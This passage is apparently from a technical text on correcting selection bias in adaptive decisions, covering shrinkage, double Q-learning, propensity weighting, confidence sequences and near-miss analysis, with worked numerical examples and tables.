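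Companies that run thousands of similar experiments have plenty of comparable results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested two versions of shrinkage at Meta. One assumed the same variance for every experiment. The other, the hybrid, assumed a larger variance for experiments with extreme results and so shrank their estimates proportionally less. If the noise variance and the general variance setting are both 1, the first version shrinks estimates of 1 and 10 to 0.5 and 5, and the hybrid shrinks them to 0.33 and 9.6.

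Mudd and colleagues compared the estimates from 167 experiments with the results of repeating each experiment on new participants. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. The hybrid suits cases where a few changes really have very large effects. If extreme results come from long-tailed errors, as with the unreliable automatic scorer described earlier, the hybrid barely reduces the worst overestimates.

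Shrinkage also doesn't make up for missing results. Mudd and colleagues distinguish between launching the best of many different changes, where a correct prior is enough, and testing one change repeatedly but analysing only the tests it passed. A useless change with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty. In the second case, the analyst also needs the failed tests or an explicit correction for their absence.

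### Selection on one half, evaluation on the other

An agent that doesn't trust its prior can split the data, using one half to choose an option and the other half to estimate that option's value. Luck in the second half doesn't influence the choice, so the estimate is correct on average.

Choosing from only half the data makes the agent's choice less reliable. In the example with three options, estimates from half the data have a noise variance of 2 instead of 1. The option that looks best in the first half has an average true value of 0.49, compared with 0.60 for the option that looks best in all the data.

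Splitting can also remove the bias behind the hot stove effect. Nie and colleagues describe a version in which the agent draws two outcomes each time it chooses an option. The choice rule uses only the first, and the analyst estimates the option's average from the second, so the number of outcomes in the analyst's set doesn't depend on their values.

But splitting the data means the analyst discards half of it. Nie and colleagues compared methods by their mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, which counts both bias and random error. In runs of 8 to 40 rounds, the error with splitting was 1–35% larger than with the plain averages it was meant to correct.

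### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt applied the same idea to Q-learning, in which overestimates spread from one situation to earlier ones. *Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, A and B:

1. After each action, choose at random which set to update.
2. If it is A, find the action with the highest A estimate in the next situation.
3. Move A's estimate for the previous action towards the reward plus γ times B's estimate for the action found in step 2.
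4. If it is B, do the same with the two sets swapped.

A lucky result that raises an action's value in set A does not raise its value in set B. The agent can still use the average of the two sets to choose its actions. On the roulette problem, where Q-learning valued one-dollar bets that lose money on average at more than $20, the new method approached the true values much faster.

Double Q-learning tends to underestimate instead. The action that looks best in A is sometimes not the best one, and B then gives an unbiased estimate of an inferior action. Suppose three actions have true values one unit apart, and each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest single estimate is on average 0.22 above the best action's true value. The double estimate is on average 0.32 below it, because an inferior action looks best in A 27% of the time. If all three actions are equally good,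 the double estimate has no bias, while the single one is on average 0.85 too high.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, show that these underestimates can cause lasting harm when the agent's updates are only approximate, because the estimates can settle at several levels, some of which lead to inferior actions. Ren and colleagues put a lower limit on the values used in updates, which improved results on Atari games. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) points out that neither method lets the user control the size of its bias, and proposes one with an adjustable setting.

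Large neural networks make it harder to keep the two sets of estimates separate. Double DQN, a widely used method, uses an older copy of the same network as its second set, so the two sets share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets on different samples of the agent's experience, although the sets shared most of the network. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and gave better results on 47 of 57 Atari games.

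### Weighting outcomes by propensity

The hot stove effect requires a different correction, because the agent has too few results from options that started badly. If it chooses at random and records each option's propensity, the probability of choosing it in that round, it can give more weight to the results it was unlikely to see:

weighted estimate = (sum of outcome / propensity over the rounds in which the agent chose the option) / (total number of rounds)

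Suppose B would deliver on time this week, and the manager orders from B with probability 10%. The week adds 1/0.1 = 10 to the sum if the manager orders from B, and 0 otherwise. Its expected contribution is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as with full feedback. The propensity, here 10%, may depend on all earlier results, as long as the manager sets it before seeing this week's result.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, explain that the denominator matters as well. The plain average divides by the number of times the agent tried the option, which depends on luck. The weighted estimate avoids this dependence by dividing by the total number of rounds.

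In the earlier example with three draws, two options each succeed half the time, and the agent tries each once. Suppose the agent now gives the third draw to the leader only 90% of the time, and chooses between the options with equal probability after a tie. The weighted estimate for option 1 is the average of its first result and its weighted result from the third draw.

| First results (option 1, option 2) | Propensity of option 1 in the third draw | Expected plain average | Expected weighted estimate |
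|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 90% | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The weighted estimate is right on average, but the greedy rule would make this correction impossible. The propensity in the third row would be 0, so the agent would never see a result there to weight. That row's expected estimate would fall from 0.25 to 0, and the mean would fall to 0.4375, the same as the plain average under that rule.

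UCB rules cause the same problem because they choose without randomness, so every propensity is 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting the estimates with their formula for the bias instead. In the earlier example of a million choices between two suppliers, an analyst would raise the estimate for the worse supplier by about 0.3 percentage points.

### Small propensities and large errors

A weighted estimate can be correct on average and still be useless in a single case. In the third row of the table, a success in the third draw would count as 10 and give an estimate of 5 for an option whose outcomes can't exceed 1.

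Suppose B is on time 90% of the time, and the manager orders from B with the same propensity every week for 1,000 weeks. The standard error of the weighted estimate is then:

| Propensity | Expected orders from B | Simple weighting | Weighting with an accurate guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 100 | 9.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 10 | 30 points | 9.5 points |

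The last column shows *augmented* weighting. The analyst starts each round with a guess of the option's average outcome, based only on earlier rounds. If the agent chooses the option, the analyst adds (outcome − guess) / propensity. A poor guess makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) calls propensity weighting standard for adaptive experiments and gives guarantees for both versions.

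Even with augmented weighting, ordinary confidence intervals can be misleading. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that divides the first half of its trials evenly between two equally good options, then gives 90% of the second half to the one that looks better. An option's weighted estimate ends up close to the truth if it starts well and so gets many trials, but varies widely if it starts badly and so gets few. Across both cases, the estimates do not follow the normal distribution that the usual intervals assume.

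One solution is to give less weight to rounds in which the propensity was small. The simplest version makes each round's weight proportional to the square root of the propensity, so every round contributes about equally to the variance. An outcome with a propensity of 1% then counts 10 times as much as one with a propensity of 100%, instead of 100 times. This introduces a small bias, which disappears in long experiments. The method also requires propensities to shrink more slowly than 1/t, where t is the round number, so the agent must explore more than the lowest-regret rules do.

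Hadad and colleagues tested this on three options with a form of Thompson sampling that kept every propensity above a slowly falling minimum. Intervals built with their adaptive weights contained the true value about as often as intended, even when an inferior option had only about 50 trials in 100,000 rounds. Ordinary intervals around the plain average missed the true value far too often when the options were equal or nearly so. But the plain average often had a smaller mean squared error, especially when the options differed clearly. An analyst may therefore prefer the plain average for a single best guess and the weighted estimate for an interval.

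These methods estimate the average reward of an option. A firm may instead want to know how well its learning rule would do if the rule were run again from the start, since another run could lead to different choices. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) fits a simulator to the recorded data and uses it to estimate the reward any rule would produce.

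### Taking the choice rule into account

Nie and colleagues developed another correction, which uses the rule that produced the choices. The usual likelihood method estimates the true averages by choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Their method does the same, but calculates that probability only among histories in which the rule would have made the same sequence of choices. If the agent dropped an option early, most of these histories contain poor early results for that option whatever its true average, so such results count less against it.

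The method requires randomness in the choices, because otherwise each choice would have a probability of either 0 or 1. Nie and colleagues therefore add random noise to each option's score before the rule picks the highest. The analyst can then calculate the probability of every choice from the scores.

In runs of 8 to 40 rounds with two or five options, between 2% and 18% of the original bias remained. For example, the greedy rule's bias of −0.32 after 16 rounds with two options fell by about 92%. Mean squared errors, as a percentage of the plain average's error without added noise, were:

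| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | 40–99% |
| Splitting the data | 101–135% |
| Propensity weighting (epsilon-greedy only) | 244–399% |

After 1,000 rounds of the greedy rule, the conditional method's error was about 1% of the original error or less. Much of that improvement probably came from the added noise rather than the calculation. With true averages of 1 and 0.75 and noise of the size used, an agent that knew both averages would still choose the worse option about 44% of the time. An agent that explores this much gets plenty of data on both options but gives up reward that the greedy rule might have earned.

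### Intervals that allow for early stopping

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when the number of trials is fixed in advance. If an analyst tests an option that has no effect, checks the results at ten evenly spaced times and stops at the first apparent effect, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) develops versions that are valid however the experimenter decides to stop. The experimenter can recompute the interval after every observation and stop at any time, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains.

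A simple way to build an interval that stays valid whenever the analyst stops is to divide the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n trials gets a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), so the first gets a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and all the shares add up to 1. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard inequality then gives an interval of ±0.25 after 100 trials, compared with ±0.14 if the analyst had fixed 100 trials in advance. More refined methods give narrower intervals.

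Because these intervals hold for every number of trials at once, they remain valid when the results determine how often the agent tries the option, even under the greedy rule. If the analyst also divides the 5% among the options, the interval for the apparent winner is valid too. The intervals don't make the estimate itself less biased, but they do show how little the manager has learned about B. After B's single late delivery, its interval would still run from 0% to 100%.

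Hadad and colleagues found that such intervals are often wider than necessary. Constructing the intervals also requires some knowledge of the outcomes, such as their limits or maximum variance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduces approximate versions for large samples, which need weaker assumptions and can be used on problems where no exact method is available.

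### Comparing a result with what would have happened anyway

None of these corrections would show whether the Monday calls cause punctual deliveries. To find out, the manager needs to skip the call in some weeks, chosen at random. If the manager called only when worried about a delivery, calls would come before the riskiest deliveries and might appear to cause delays.

Suppose the manager tosses a coin each Monday for 40 weeks and makes the call in 20 of them. If 19 deliveries arrive on time in each group, the calls probably don't have a large effect. But with so few weeks, chance could produce or hide a difference of about 14 percentage points, so the calls could still have a smaller effect.

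If the manager can't experiment, suppliers that nobody called can serve as a baseline. Suppose A's on-time rate rose from 70% to 95% after the calls began, while the rate for similar suppliers that nobody called rose from 71% to 95%. The calls then account for at most 1 percentage point of A's 25-point improvement, provided that A would otherwise have improved as much as the others.

For a language model trained on outcome rewards, a program can estimate the value of a single step by restarting the attempt many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, then comparing the success rates. This requires many more attempts.

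An agent needs to set its targets before the results arrive and keep them the same for every option. Otherwise, the shop owner in the earlier example could call almost any week a success. Recording actual sales alongside successes and failures preserves differences that those two categories alone would hide.

Expected results belong in the record too. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* uses the term *postdecision surprise* for the actual value of a decision minus its expected value. If a company's chosen projects had an average forecast of 1.20 and an average result of 0.60, it can estimate how much to shrink the forecast for the next project it chooses. Managers have to write down forecasts when they make them, because they may later remember them as closer to the result than they were. Zollo's findings on manuals suggest that writing down the reasoning may also help. However, the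 case of the overconfident team leader shows that accurate forecasts don't prove the reasons behind them are right.

### Learning from what almost happened

Some outcomes are too rare for any of these comparisons. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organizations also study *near-histories*, events that almost happened. An airline with no collisions to learn from may still have many near misses to study.

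Suppose an airport expects one collision and a hundred near misses every ten years. A new procedure that halves both would usually be undetectable in the collision record, but would reduce near misses from about ten a year to five. The manager could similarly record how many minutes before the deadline each delivery arrived, because a supplier that always arrives with two minutes to spare is less reliable than its perfect record suggests.

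People can draw the wrong lesson from near-histories, as March, Sproull and Tamuz recognized. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, one airline may conclude that its procedures are dangerous and another that its pilots can handle danger. Near misses may also have different causes from accidents. If a new procedure halved near misses but doubled the chance that each one ended in a collision, it would not make flying safer. People also have to imagine what would have happened next, and their existing beliefs can influence the answer. An organization can reduce the risk of drawing the wrong lesson by deciding in advance what counts as a near miss and checking, over many years or airports, whether near misses predict accidents.

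### What to record at the time of choice

An analyst can apply some corrections to an old record, but others depend on information that is hard or impossible to recover later.

| Correction | What the agent must do or record at the time |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Keep the results of all comparable options, including failures, and the number of trials behind each |
| Splitting a completed set of results | Keep the individual outcomes |
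| Splitting under adaptive sampling | Keep the second set of outcomes hidden from the choice rule |
| Propensity weighting and adaptive weights | Choose at random and record the propensities |
| Conditional likelihood | Add noise to the scores and record the rule, its settings and the choices |
| Confidence sequences | Keep every outcome, with its option and order |
| Control groups | Assign the action at random and record the assignment |
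| Comparing forecasts with results | Write down forecasts and targets before the outcome |
| Near-histories | Record how close each outcome came to being different |

An analyst can sometimes recalculate missing propensities from a saved copy of the program and all the data it had used by the time of each choice. Without these, the analyst can estimate propensities from how often the agent chose each option. Hadad and colleagues mention a similar method for UCB rules. It sets a minimum propensity to prevent extreme weights, but it doesn't guarantee valid confidence intervals. If the true propensity was zero, the missing outcomes can only come from new trials or someone else's record.
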